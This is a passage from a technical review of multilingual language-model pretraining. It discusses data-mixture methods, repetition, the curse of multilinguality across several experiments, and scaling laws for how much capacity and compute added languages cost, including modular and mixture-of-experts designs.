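Training all the proxies takes about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. The regression only has to rank the mixtures correctly for the large model, not predict its loss. Assuming that the proxies' ranking will hold at the larger size is a strong assumption for languages, because Longpre and colleagues found that transfer improves with model size, and a model with 1 million parameters may have too little capacity to show much of it. A language with a 0.1% share would also get only 1 million tokens in each proxy run.

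DoReMi (2023) needs fewer runs. It trains a small reference model, then a small proxy model. While the proxy trains, DoReMi repeatedly raises the weight of the domains where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's. The weights, averaged over training, become the mixture for the large model. *CausalMix* (2026) classes this as distributionally robust optimisation, which is another form of the worst-first objective. The comparison with a reference model matters for languages because it keeps a noisy corpus from being given more and more tokens merely for having a high loss. Cao and colleagues left DoReMi out of their tests because it finds a mixture for one data budget and can't predict the best mixture for a different budget.

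Online methods adjust the mixture while the large model trains. One such method, described in *CausalMix*, treats the choice of domain as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each domain's reward is unknown, and shifts tokens towards the domains with the highest current reward. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the losses of RegMix's proxy models throughout training, not just at the end, to predict a good mixture for each stage. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens, RegMix-D beat RegMix and DoReMi across 13 tasks, and it beat RegMix even when it used only a quarter as many proxies.

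All of these results come from domains, mostly in English. In *TREX*, Won, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied proxy regression to language shares, but to choose the text for training a tokenizer. Their proxies are small tokenizers and the target is how compactly they encode text, so the result is not evidence about transfer in the language model. The closest test on languages is again Cao and colleagues' comparison, which included two mixing laws designed for domains, by Ye and colleagues and by Shukor and colleagues. Their mixtures reached total losses of 25.330 and 25.544, well above the 24.440 of equal shares. Cao and colleagues, too, were testing rivals to their own method, but their results give little reason to expect that methods for domains will work unchanged on languages.

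### Whether the best mixture changes with scale

He and colleagues conclude that the best mixture for normalised losses is the same at every model size and token budget, while Guo and colleagues find that it shifts as the token budget grows. Both conclusions follow largely from the form of their scaling laws.

In the family law, γ is the same at every scale, so dividing by the single-family loss removes everything that depends on N or D, and the optimal mixture doesn't change with scale. The same is true of ShapleyLaw, apart from its caps on scarce languages. The evidence for a constant γ comes from models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, so it doesn't cover the sizes developers now train. Without this normalisation, the family law's optimal mixture does change with scale, because the families' losses fall at different rates. The best Chinese share rose from 21.8% at 85 million parameters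 to 24.0% at 1.2 billion, while the best Romance share fell.

In CLIMB, a language's share affects only the part of its loss above the irreducible loss E, which shrinks at a language-specific rate β. The budget D cancels out of the target proportions only if every β is equal. If two languages have β of 0.25 and 0.35 and start with equal effective shares, a tenfold increase in D changes the split to about 53% and 47%, in favour of the language whose loss falls more slowly. The transfer term also weakens in longer runs, so languages that benefited from transfer need more text of their own. Guo and colleagues report that simpler or less-resourced languages get larger shares in short runs, while longer runs shift tokens towards more complex and diverse languages. CLIMB's form seems more plausible here, since Fernandes and colleagues found in translation models that the irreducible loss didn't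 depend on the share.

The disagreement matters little in practice for languages with plenty of text, because the shift is slow and the total loss changes little near its minimum.

Repetition causes much larger shifts, and neither law accounts for it. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with a large supply of English web text and searched for the mixture with the lowest loss on Wikipedia. The best Wikipedia share fell as the run got longer, because the same share meant more passes over the articles. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share in a run one-sixteenth of the target length differed by 85 percentage points from the best share at the target length.

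They corrected this by shortening the corpora along with the run. If a test run has a sixteenth of the tokens and uses a sixteenth of each corpus, every share implies the same number of epochs as in the full run. The error then fell to 10 points, but for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it rose from 25 points to 55. The correction also did not beat extrapolation from four runs of increasing length, which came within 1.4 points for the largest model but used 94% as many tokens as the target run.

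The experiment used only English, but the same arithmetic applies to a small language. At a 1% share, a run of 1 trillion tokens makes about three passes over the 3.2 billion tokens of Basque in HPLT 3.0. A test run of 10 billion tokens would use only 3% of that corpus, without repeating any text, and would make a high Basque share look safer than it is. Cutting the Basque text to 32 million tokens for the test run restores the three passes.

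The results of Sedova and colleagues suggest why this works reasonably well but not perfectly. A shorter run lowers the best number of epochs, a smaller corpus raises it, and the two effects may only partly cancel out.

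## What adding smaller languages does to larger ones: the curse of multilinguality

The scaling laws and objectives in the previous sections assume a fixed list of languages. Developers have been wary of lengthening that list since 2019, when Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to an encoder eventually made it worse at the ones it already covered. They called this the curse of multilinguality. Some later experiments have reproduced the effect and others have found almost none, largely because the teams held different things constant while they added languages.

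### The experiment that named the curse

While preparing XLM-R, the team trained smaller encoders on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages, all with the same architecture and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Every set included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy on XNLI, especially for Swahili and Urdu, which have little text. After that, accuracy fell in every language. The average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100, and models trained on Common Crawl text followed the same trend.

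Conneau and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between transfer and the dilution of the model's capacity, in which dilution eventually outweighs transfer. To test this, they made the models wider, from 768 numbers per token with 7 languages to 960 with 30 and 1,152 with 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the wider 100-language model still lagged behind. They attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary. If 150,000 entries were divided equally, each language would get about 21,000 in a 7-language model and 1,500 in a 100-language one. Enlarging the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 entries raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the team shrank the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters the same.

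The widening test shows that a larger model can make up for the fall, but it doesn't show that dilution caused the fall. A wider model is usually better at everything, and the 7-language model kept its original width. If it had been widened too, it might well still have scored higher.

### Three questions under one name

"Does adding languages hurt?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ.

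If the total number of training tokens is fixed, every new language takes tokens from the existing ones. With equal shares, going from 7 to 100 languages cuts French from 14.3% of the run to 1%. A model trained on 93% less French text will be worse at French, however many parameters it has. Conneau and colleagues do not report training longer on the larger sets of languages, so having less text per language probably explains a good deal of their 4.1-point fall.

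A developer can instead lengthen the run so that French keeps all its tokens. If the model still predicts French less well, the harm is interference in the strict sense, because the model trained on as much French as before.

The third question is whether that interference comes from limited capacity. Answering it requires training models of several sizes, with each size trained once on the short list of languages and once on the long list. If limited capacity is the cause, the harm should shrink as the models grow.

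A small study by Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, shows how much the design matters. The researchers trained four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. The total number of tokens was either fixed at 500 million or grew with the number of languages, the languages' shares of the data were either equal or realistic, and the tests covered either all the training languages or only ten large ones. They checked whether texts with similar meanings had similar representations, both within a language and between translations.

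Results got consistently worse in four of the eight set-ups. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved, and these were mostly the set-ups in which the tested languages kept a lot of text. With a fixed total split equally, going from 10 to 100 languages cuts each language's text from 50 million tokens to 5 million. But when the ten large languages kept all their tokens, their results stayed roughly level.

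### Opposite effects in very small models

The main early evidence on interference comes from *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023). For each of 252 languages, the researchers trained models on that language alone, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, as far as the available text allowed. They then kept that text and added 10 million to 1 billion tokens, divided equally among ten other languages. In all, they trained more than 10,000 models, the largest with 45 million parameters.

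Like Jeha and colleagues with Arabic, they converted each result into an amount of text, using a curve of performance against corpus size for models trained on one language alone. In the largest of their three model sizes, adding 1 billion tokens from similar languages had these average effects:

| Text in the tested language | Equivalent change in that text |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 22% more |
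| 1 billion tokens | 63% less |

Across all the experiments, low-resource languages gained up to 33%, while some high-resource languages did as badly as if they had lost more than 85% of their text. The gains depended mainly on how similar the added languages were in grammar to the low-resource language, and shared vocabulary made only a marginal difference.

The 22% gain in the table, on a corpus of 1 million tokens, is 220,000 tokens, so it took about 4,500 tokens of other languages to replace one in the tested language. The 63% drop is probably less serious than it sounds. Chang and colleagues found that extra text helped mainly the larger models, so in models this small the curve of loss against training text is already fairly flat at 1 billion tokens, and a small rise in loss corresponds to a large amount of missing text.

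Adding other languages still harms high-resource languages, and neither lost training text nor the tokenizer can explain it. Chang and colleagues cite 2021 work by Rust and colleagues suggesting that the curse might come from multilingual tokenizers splitting each language less well. To rule this out, Chang and colleagues gave the tested language its own tokenizer and kept it unchanged when they added the others. They think limited model capacity is the likely cause.

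### Raising the English share from 0 to 100%

Foroutan and colleagues studied the same question with models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, the smaller about 24 times the size of Chang and colleagues' largest. In one experiment, they mixed English with 29 other languages from the mT5 corpus in two ways. The first fixed the total at about 100 billion tokens, so adding English reduced the amount of text in the other languages. The second kept the other languages at a combined total of about 90 billion tokens and added English to that, for up to 224 billion tokens in all. The table gives the resulting token counts for English and Swahili.

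| English share | English, fixed total | Swahili, fixed total | English, added on top | Swahili, added on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 billion | 897 million | 22 billion | 1,005 million |
| 40% | 40 billion | 672 million | 59 billion | 996 million |
| 60% | 58 billion | 431 million | 134 billion | 1,005 million |

When the total amount of training text was fixed, the average loss in the other languages stayed fairly stable up to an English share of about 40% and then rose. When English was added without removing text in other languages, their loss barely changed even at a 60% share, although the model trained on six times as much English as at 20%. Both model sizes showed this pattern. A large English share therefore seems to harm other languages because the model trains on less of their text.

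With a fixed total, a 40% English share leaves the other languages with 40% fewer tokens than in a run without English. Under the Chinchilla law with β = 0.3, that cut alone would make the data term 17% larger. Performance stayed stable in this range, so English text probably made up for some of the missing tokens, which fits Jeha and colleagues' results for Arabic.

This experiment adds a large language to smaller ones, whereas the usual worry is about adding smaller languages to larger ones. The models with English added on top also trained for more steps, and this extra training gave them an advantage and may have hidden some interference.

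### From 25 to 400 languages

In the other experiment, Foroutan and colleagues compared the natural distribution with temperature sampling while keeping English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens. The remaining 60 billion went to the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages with the most text in FineWeb2. The last two columns show how many tokens the 25 largest of those languages received.

| Languages besides English | English loss, natural distribution | English loss, temperature 3.3 | 25 largest, natural | 25 largest, temperature 3.3 |
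|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60.1 billion | 60.1 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 55.8 billion | 40.2 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55.1 billion | 30.5 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55.0 billion | 25.3 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55.0 billion | 22.1 billion |

Under the natural distribution, loss on English was the same with 400 other languages as with 25. Average accuracy on English benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 49.6%, well within the margin of error. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages itself does not matter.

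The result shows that a developer can add hundreds of languages at their natural shares with almost no harm to English, but most of those languages barely benefit. Harm to English was easy to avoid because the natural distribution gave the 375 added languages only about 5 billion tokens together, or 5% of the run. The 300 smallest shared roughly 100 million, an average of some 300,000 tokens each, so the model can hardly have learned them.

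Temperature sampling gave the added languages 38 billion tokens and raised the English loss by 0.032, or about 3% in perplexity. The loss rose more for the other large languages, by up to about 0.1. Most of that increase could come from having less text in those languages. The 25 largest languages had 63% fewer tokens with 400 languages than with 25, which would enlarge the data term by 35% if β is 0.3. If the data term started at about 0.3, this would be enough to produce the whole increase.

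Control runs partly support this explanation. Each time Foroutan and colleagues added languages, for example going from 25 to 50, they lengthened the training so that the existing languages kept the same number of tokens. The loss in those languages then stayed level under the natural distribution and still rose under temperature sampling, but by less. The length of these runs is unclear because the paper gives a total of 90 billion tokens, while its own counts and shares imply up to 150 billion.

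The rise in the English loss needs a different explanation, because English always had 40 billion tokens. The timing does not fit well with the explanation Foroutan and colleagues offer, which is a loss of transfer from German, French and other large languages. Going from 25 to 50 languages took 20 billion tokens from the 25 largest and raised the English loss by 0.006. Going from 200 to 400 took only 3 billion from them and raised it by 0.011. If lost transfer were the main cause, the first step should have raised the loss more. The differences are small enough for chance to play a part, but the pattern suggests that the cause lies in the smallest languages themselves.

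The text in those languages is noisy, and the model probably trains on it repeatedly. Under temperature sampling, the 200 smallest of the 400 languages got 7.6 billion tokens, about 38 million each on average. Corpora that far down the FineWeb2 list are tiny, so to reach 38 million tokens the model probably went over the same few pages several times. Foroutan and colleagues also blame noisy text, but they did not train a model on a cleaned or unrepeated version, so their results do not separate the effects of noise, repetition and the variety of languages.

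### Pixel models from 4 to 16 languages

One experiment excludes several of these explanations. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (October 2026), Kesen, Kunz and colleagues trained models that process text as images. Such a model cuts a picture of the text into small patches and learns to fill in hidden ones, so it has no vocabulary to divide among languages.

They started with English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian, then increased the number of languages to 8 and then 16. Each language had about 7.5 billion patches of text, which the models went through about 4.3 times regardless of the number of languages. All 16 languages have plenty of web text, so noisy data is unlikely to explain the results. The next table shows scores for the four original languages on SIB-200, which tests recognising the topic of a sentence, and for English on GLUE, a set of language-understanding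 tasks.

| Test | 4 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 86 million | 16 languages, 307 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, English | 86.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Topic, Hindi | 84.0 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Topic, Ukrainian | 83.8 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| Topic, Chinese | 82.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| GLUE, English | 76.2 | 73.3 | 79.6 |

The small model got worse at all four languages when it was trained on 16, and the averages for these languages fell on all five of Kesen and colleagues' benchmarks. The two models trained on 8 languages scored 75.3 and 75.6 on GLUE, between the scores of the other models. One had added only languages in Latin script and the other only languages in new scripts, so the new languages lowered the GLUE score about as much whether or not they shared a script with English.

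The large model recovered the losses on average, though its Hindi and Chinese topic scores remained slightly below those of the small 4-language model. Kesen and colleagues read this as evidence that capacity relieves the curse. Like the XLM-R comparison, theirs lacks a large model trained on fewer languages, in this case a 307-million-parameter model trained on 4. They also trained each model only once. To keep the text per language constant, they quadrupled the batch size and doubled the learning rate between 4 and 16 languages, which could itself have affected the scores. Still, the scores changed in a consistent direction across five benchmarks, which makes this some of the best evidence of interference between languages that all have enough clean text.

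### Weighing the explanations

| Experiment | Larger languages kept their text | Vocabulary could explain the result | Noisy text could explain it | Effect on larger languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R encoders, 7 to 100 languages | Probably not | Yes | Possibly | Accuracy fell |
| Models up to 45 million parameters, 10 languages added | Yes | No | Possibly | Loss rose |
| English at 40 billion tokens, natural distribution | Yes | No | Hardly any in the mixture | No change |
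| English at 40 billion tokens, temperature 3.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Loss rose by 0.032 |
| Pixel models, 4 to 16 languages | Yes | No | Unlikely | Scores fell |

Losing training text is probably the largest cause of the decline developers see in larger languages, since most developers work with a fixed budget. It is also the easiest cause to understand, and "curse" hardly seems the right word for it. But it cannot explain the three cases in the table where larger languages kept their text and still got worse.

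A poor tokenizer can worsen interference between languages, but it is not the source of it. Enlarging the vocabulary improved results in the XLM-R experiment. But interference also appeared in Chang and colleagues' models, which kept the tested language's tokenizer unchanged, and in pixel models, which have no tokenizer. When von Rad and colleagues tested different tokenizers, transfer stayed almost unchanged.

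Noise and repetition best explain the slow rise in the English loss under temperature sampling. They do not explain the results for the pixel models, where limited capacity is the most plausible cause. Limited capacity would also explain why interference is clearest in models with less than 100 million parameters, while models with 1 to 3 billion show little of it. Longpre and colleagues likewise found a penalty that shrinks as models grow, and the next section uses their measurements to express that penalty in parameters and computing power.

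*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about small models. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one propose the next few tokens, which the large one then checks. It works well only if the two models make similar predictions. In the Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the small model's predictions tended to differ more from the large one's in languages with less text, such as Guarani or Igbo, than in Spanish or German.

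The amount of text alone does not obviously explain this pattern. When Chang and colleagues trained models on only 1 million tokens of one language, models of different sizes performed about equally well, because there was too little text for the extra parameters to matter. A large gap between small and large multilingual models in languages with little text therefore suggests that the larger models gain more from other languages. However, the correlation was only moderate, and the thirteen languages compared also differ in grammar and in how closely they are related to the large languages. Paudel and colleagues also did not vary the number of training languages, so their results cannot show that dropping some would have helped the small models.

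### How much space languages need in principle

If capacity is the problem, how much of it does another language need? Bafna and colleagues proved in August 2026 that the answer can be very little, at least for one kind of capacity. Their theorem concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words or texts. The length of the list is its dimension. They require three things of a multilingual set of embeddings:

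1. Within each language, the ranking of concepts by similarity is the same as in a good reference set. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "bark" there, the same holds for the German words.
2. A word is closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept, in any language.
3. No two embeddings are so close together that the model cannot tell them apart.

The minimum dimension that meets all three conditions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

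The proof that this is enough works by construction. Take the reference embedding z of a concept, attach a separate list u that is the same for every word in a given language, and rescale the result. In the simplest version, where both parts have length 1, the similarity of concept c in language l and concept d in language m is just an average:

similarity = [cos(z_c, z_d) + cos(u_l, u_m)] / 2

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Within one language, the second term is always 1, so the original ranking of concepts stays the same. For translations, the first term is 1, so a translation is closer than any other concept as long as the language vectors are more similar to one another than any two concepts are.

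Suppose the two most similar concepts, say "cat" and "dog", have a cosine of 0.8, and every pair of language vectors has a cosine between 0.85 and 0.95. "Cat" and "Katze" then have a similarity of at least 0.925, while "cat" and a word for "dog" in any language have at most 0.9. The number of language vectors that fit into that narrow range of angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so the dimension needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. It can't grow more slowly than that, because the versions of a single concept in all the languages have to stay distinguishable. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions can be enough for 7,000 languages, compared with the 768 dimensions that the smallest XLM-R test models had in total.

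So there is no geometric reason why a hundred languages should crowd one another out of an embedding space. But the theorem shows only that a suitable arrangement exists, not that training on real text would find it. It also assumes that all languages share the same concepts with the same relations between them, which Bafna and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

More importantly for language models, the proof assumes that every word is already in its correct position in the space. A model has to learn which strings of letters in each language belong to which concept, and how each language inflects and orders its words. Unrelated languages share little of this, so the amount to store probably grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of languages. Dimension is also only one part of a model's capacity, and predicting the next token requires more than placing translations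 near one another. The theorem is therefore compatible with a capacity limit in trained models. Its main value is in ruling out one popular explanation of that limit, in which each language takes up its own part of the space.

### Whether small languages ever help large ones

Adding text in a low-resource language did not measurably lower the loss of a high-resource language that already had plenty of text in any of these experiments. Chang and colleagues found that languages with large corpora consistently did worse in multilingual models. When the XLM-R experiment went from 7 to 15 languages, the gains went mainly to Swahili and Urdu, which are low-resource. Foroutan and colleagues think English benefited from German and French, but those languages also had a lot of text.

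The closest thing to a direct test comes from the models Foroutan and colleagues trained without any English, since these have the most to gain from other languages. When the combined share of 1,789 small languages rose from 6% to 33%, the English loss went up. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the main text is explicit.) The small languages still took tokens from German and French, so the experiment shows that they are less useful for English than German and French are, but not that they harm it.

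Small languages have too little text to help large ones much, even where transfer works well, so better experiments would probably not change the practical answer. HPLT 3.0 has 3.2 billion tokens of Basque and 658 billion of Spanish. If each Basque token replaced 0.2 Spanish tokens, which is a generous assumption, one pass over all the Basque text would be worth 640 million tokens of Spanish. That would increase the Spanish data by 0.1% and, with β = 0.3, shrink the data term of the Spanish loss by 0.03%. A developer who adds Basque should therefore do it to improve the model's Basque.

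Adding a small language does limited harm to larger ones, as long as the developer does not repeat its text too often, because it takes up little of the training run. One pass over the Basque corpus, for example, is 0.3% of a run of 1 trillion tokens. The harm becomes noticeable when hundreds of small languages together get a third of the run, as they did under temperature sampling.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

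No published experiment varies noise, repetition and capacity separately while the existing languages keep their text. A suitable one could start with ten large languages, a fixed number of tokens for each, and one tokenizer for all the runs. The researchers would then add the same number of tokens in one of three forms:

- the text of 200 small languages, with its usual noise and repetition
- the same text after careful cleaning, repeated more often to reach the same total
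- clean text in other large languages, cut down to small corpora and repeated just as often as the cleaned text

Comparing the first two runs would show how much damage noise does, although the cleaned text would be at a disadvantage because it would be repeated more. Another run with the large languages at full size, and so without repetition, would isolate the effect of repetition. Any harm remaining in that run would have to come from the presence of more languages.

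To test whether limited capacity causes that remainder, the team would need to repeat every run at three or four model sizes, including the baseline with only the original ten languages. The XLM-R and pixel experiments both lack that baseline at a larger model size. If the gap between the baseline and the run with clean, unrepeated text closed as the models grew, limited capacity would be the natural explanation. If the gap stayed the same at every size, the more likely cause would be the training procedure, such as a learning rate that suits ten languages but not thirty. Each condition would also need several runs with different random seeds, since the effect of 400 languages on English was only about 0.03.

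## How much capacity and compute more languages cost

If added languages harm existing ones partly because the model's capacity is limited, a larger model should undo some of the harm. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much larger the model has to be and how much longer it has to train. Other researchers have tried to avoid most of the extra computation by adding parameters that the model uses for only some tokens.

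### The ATLAS law for the number of languages

Besides their law for effective data, Longpre and colleagues fitted a simpler one that only counts languages. For this they used their runs on one language, on two languages and on equal shares of 4 to 50 languages. The law is

L = L_∞ + A · K^φ/N^α + B · K^ψ/D_t^β

L_∞ is the irreducible loss and D_t is the number of tokens per language, so the model trains on K · D_t tokens in total. With one language, the formula is the Chinchilla law. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04 and explained at least 87% of the variation in loss.

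Because φ is positive, the capacity term grows as languages are added. Going from 1 language to 50 multiplies it by 50^0.11, or 1.54. Because ψ is negative, the data term shrinks, in this case to 86% of its previous value, if the number of tokens per language stays the same. Text in the other 49 languages partly substitutes for more text in the first. Adding languages therefore requires a larger model but less text per language.

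### The equal-loss rule

Suppose a developer wants to go from K languages to r · K without raising the loss in any of them. Many combinations of a larger model and a longer run would do. The simplest restores each term to its old value separately. The capacity term has grown by r^φ, so N^α must grow by the same factor, and the data term follows the same logic:

N′/N = r^(φ/α)

D_t′/D_t = r^(ψ/β)

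The total number of tokens then grows by a factor of r^(1 + ψ/β), because there are r times as many languages. Compute is proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it grows by a factor of r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β), or r^0.97.

This combination also takes the least compute if the original model was compute-optimal, meaning that no other model size and run length would have reached its loss with less compute. Making the model 1% larger adds as much compute as training it 1% longer, so at the optimum both changes must lower the loss by the same amount. They do when α times the capacity term equals β times the data term, and restoring both terms to their old values preserves that equality.

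The table gives the multipliers that Longpre and colleagues published for doubling and quadrupling the number of languages, with compute worked out from them.

| | Twice as many languages | Four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| Total tokens | 1.66 | 2.74 |
| Tokens per language | 0.83 | 0.685 |
| Compute | 1.96 | 3.84 |

If a model with 2 billion parameters trains on 10 languages with 20 billion tokens each, the rule gives 2.8 billion parameters and 548 billion tokens in total for 40 languages. Each language then gets 13.7 billion tokens, 32% fewer than before.

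Compute per language hardly changes when one model covers four times as many languages. Four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute and 4 times the storage. One model for all of them takes 3.84 times the compute and 1.4 times the storage, though it uses about 40% more compute per token when run than each separate model would.

The multipliers imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. At these values, a developer who quadruples the languages without enlarging the model needs almost exactly as many tokens per language as before, so about 4 times as many in total. The capacity lost and the transfer gained nearly cancel at a compute-optimal starting point. They don't cancel in a model that has trained for much longer, because its data term is already small, which leaves less for transfer to reduce. If the model and the total number of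 tokens both stay the same, both terms rise by about 16%.

### Where the rule stops applying

The law assumes equal shares and ignores repetition, so it doesn't apply to most languages with little text. In the example, Swahili would need 13.7 billion tokens, or about 18 passes over the 770 million in MADLAD-400. Some of the performance drop measured when training on many languages may come from repetition, since the 50-language mixture included languages with so little text as Bambara, Ewe and Samoan.

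The law also doesn't distinguish between languages, so it predicts that adding Portuguese to a Spanish model takes as much extra capacity and compute as adding Korean. The transfer scores suggest that Portuguese should take less.

Extrapolating beyond 50 languages is risky too. When Dag and colleagues refitted the law to their models and predicted the losses with 200 languages, the typical error was 0.63, compared with 0.045 for their own law. But the test was harsh on the older laws, because they were fitted separately for each language. Of the 50 languages tested, 38 had appeared in the fitting data only in 50-language mixtures, so the data couldn't show how their loss changes with K.

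### A module for every language

Compute depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token, so a model can gain capacity with little extra compute by storing parameters that only some tokens use. In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) did this by giving each language its own parameters. Their encoder, X-MOD, has 270 million shared parameters and another 7 million for each language, in small modules inserted in every layer. Hindi text passes through only the shared parameters and the Hindi modules. With 75 languages, the model stores about 795 million parameters but uses 277 million for any one token.

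"Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers" compares X-MOD, which gives each language its own modules, with a model that uses the same computation per token but shares one set of modules among all languages. Versions of each were trained on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages. In one series, training was lengthened as languages were added, so that the models saw just as many examples in the original 13 languages. The shared model still got worse with more languages, while X-MOD held steady or improved slightly. With 60 languages, X-MOD averaged 73.5% on XNLI and the shared model 72.5%. The gap was larger in Swahili, where X-MOD scored 66.9% and the shared model 62.1%.

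The language modules have to be there from the start of training. When Pfeiffer and colleagues trained an ordinary shared model first and added the modules afterwards, results fell as the number of languages grew, much as they did without modules. They could, however, add a new language to a finished X-MOD by freezing the model and training a module and vocabulary for that language. XNLI results were on a par with those from including the language in pretraining.

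Very small languages remained a problem. The 75-language version was less stable than the others, probably because the modules for the last 15 languages received few updates.

### Separate models for groups of languages

Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, went further and separated the whole network. They copied an existing 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model several times and continued training each copy on a different part of a 16-language corpus. They processed each text with only the copy for its language, so running the system took no more compute than running one model.

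Eight copies with two languages each worked best. After 21 billion further tokens in total, their average perplexity was 11.77, compared with 12.68 for a single model trained on the same number of tokens. All 16 languages improved. Some sharing between languages was evidently still useful, since sixteen copies with one language each did worse in every language except Swahili, which had been paired with Vietnamese, a distant language.

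The gain may not come from separate parameters alone. Each pair of languages received an eighth of the tokens, however small its corpus. If the single model sampled languages by corpus size, the paired set-up also changed the mixture, giving languages with less text more training. Perplexity fell from 13.68 to 10.52 in Hindi but only from 12.69 to 12.55 in English. When Blevins and colleagues instead grouped documents by their words into eight parts of roughly equal size, the average perplexity was 12.33, and the result for Hindi was worse than in the single model.

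Eight copies also take eight times the storage, about 13.6 billion parameters, but a developer can add a language without changing the existing copies. Blevins and colleagues trained new copies for Hebrew and three other languages, starting each from the copy for a related language. Perplexity on Hebrew was 26.21, about half the 53.08 of a single model trained on all four languages.

### The mixture-of-experts experiment

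X-MOD and the separate copies require the developer to decide in advance which parameters belong to which language. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router learns which expert each token should use. Dag and colleagues used such models to measure whether extra experts reduce the demands that extra languages place on a model.

The experiments covered all 64 combinations of four active parameter counts (93, 190, 349 and 590 million), four numbers of experts (1, 4, 16 and 32) and four language lists (1, 12, 50 and 200 languages). A model with one expert is an ordinary dense model. Each list contains the shorter ones, and temperature sampling with a = 0.3 sets each language's share of the training data. The longest runs used 32 billion tokens. Finishing each run at several lengths produced 400 trained models and 26,300 losses for individual languages.

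This design trains models on both short and long lists of languages at every level of capacity, which gives it the baseline that the XLM-R experiment and Kesen and colleagues lacked. The table shows how much the loss changes for the languages on the shorter list when the list grows, with active size and tokens per language held constant.

| Experts | 1 to 12 languages | 12 to 50 | 50 to 200 | 12 to 200 |
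|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.1075 | 0.0233 | 0.0359 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0485 | 0.0212 | 0.0188 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0498 | 0.0074 | −0.0017 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0420 | −0.0032 | −0.0046 | 0.0135 |

The columns don't add up because each covers different languages and a different part of training. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised perplexity on the original 12 by about 8% in the dense models and by 1.4% in those with 32 experts. The loss penalty was 83% smaller with the experts. This reduction ranged from 66% to 84% across three random seeds, and from 77% to 93% across three different sets of 12 languages. The penalty for English was largest when it went from being the only language to one of twelve, and using 32 experts removed only about 60% of that penalty.

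The penalty also depends on the length of the training run. In the largest models, training on 200 languages instead of 12 at first lowered the loss on the original 12, but later raised it. The ATLAS law for the number of languages would predict this, since transfer matters most while the data term is large. With 32 experts, it took about 2.7 times as much compute for the benefit to become a penalty.

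These results make limited capacity a much more convincing cause of interference, but they do not show how the experts help. Routing did not become consistently more language-specific as the number of languages grew, so the benefit may not come from giving each language its own experts, which X-MOD does by design.

### The joint law, term by term

Dag and colleagues combined the number of languages and the number of experts, here written M, in one formula for the loss in language t:

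L_t = L_∞,t + A_t · M^δ · K^φ/N^α(M,K) + B_t · M^ω · K^ψ · N^ζ/D_eff^β(M)

N counts only the active parameters. The parts work as follows.

- L_∞,t, A_t and B_t are the irreducible loss and the sizes of the other two terms, with separate values for each language.
- M^δ and M^ω let the number of experts enlarge or shrink the capacity term and the data term.
- K^φ and K^ψ do the same for the number of languages, as in ATLAS.
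- α(M,K) sets how fast the capacity term falls as the active size grows. It changes with the logarithm of M and, above 12 languages, with the logarithm of K.
- β(M) sets how fast the data term falls with more text, and also changes with the logarithm of M.
- N^ζ lets the value of additional text depend on the active size.
- D_eff is the language's own training text after a discount for repetition. It uses the saturation function from ATLAS, but the strength of the discount depends on the number of stored parameters.

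The law has 12 constants that all languages share and three more for each language, or 612 for 200 languages.

Inside each term, the effects of experts and languages multiply. At a given active size, adding languages therefore raises the capacity term by the same percentage in a dense model as in one with 32 experts. Experts help because they make the term smaller, so the same percentage increase adds less loss. Dag and colleagues also tried letting φ and ψ change with the number of experts, but this predicted no better. The net penalty can still shrink faster than the capacity term, because transfer in the data term offsets part of it.

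### What the experts cost

The extra capacity requires more memory and computing time. With 32 experts, the model with 590 million active parameters stores 9.7 billion, more than 16 times as many as the dense model. The usual estimate of 6 · N · D operations leaves out the work of moving tokens between experts, and models with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many processor-hours as dense ones. Dag and colleagues had not tuned their software for speed, so a developer could probably reduce that overhead.

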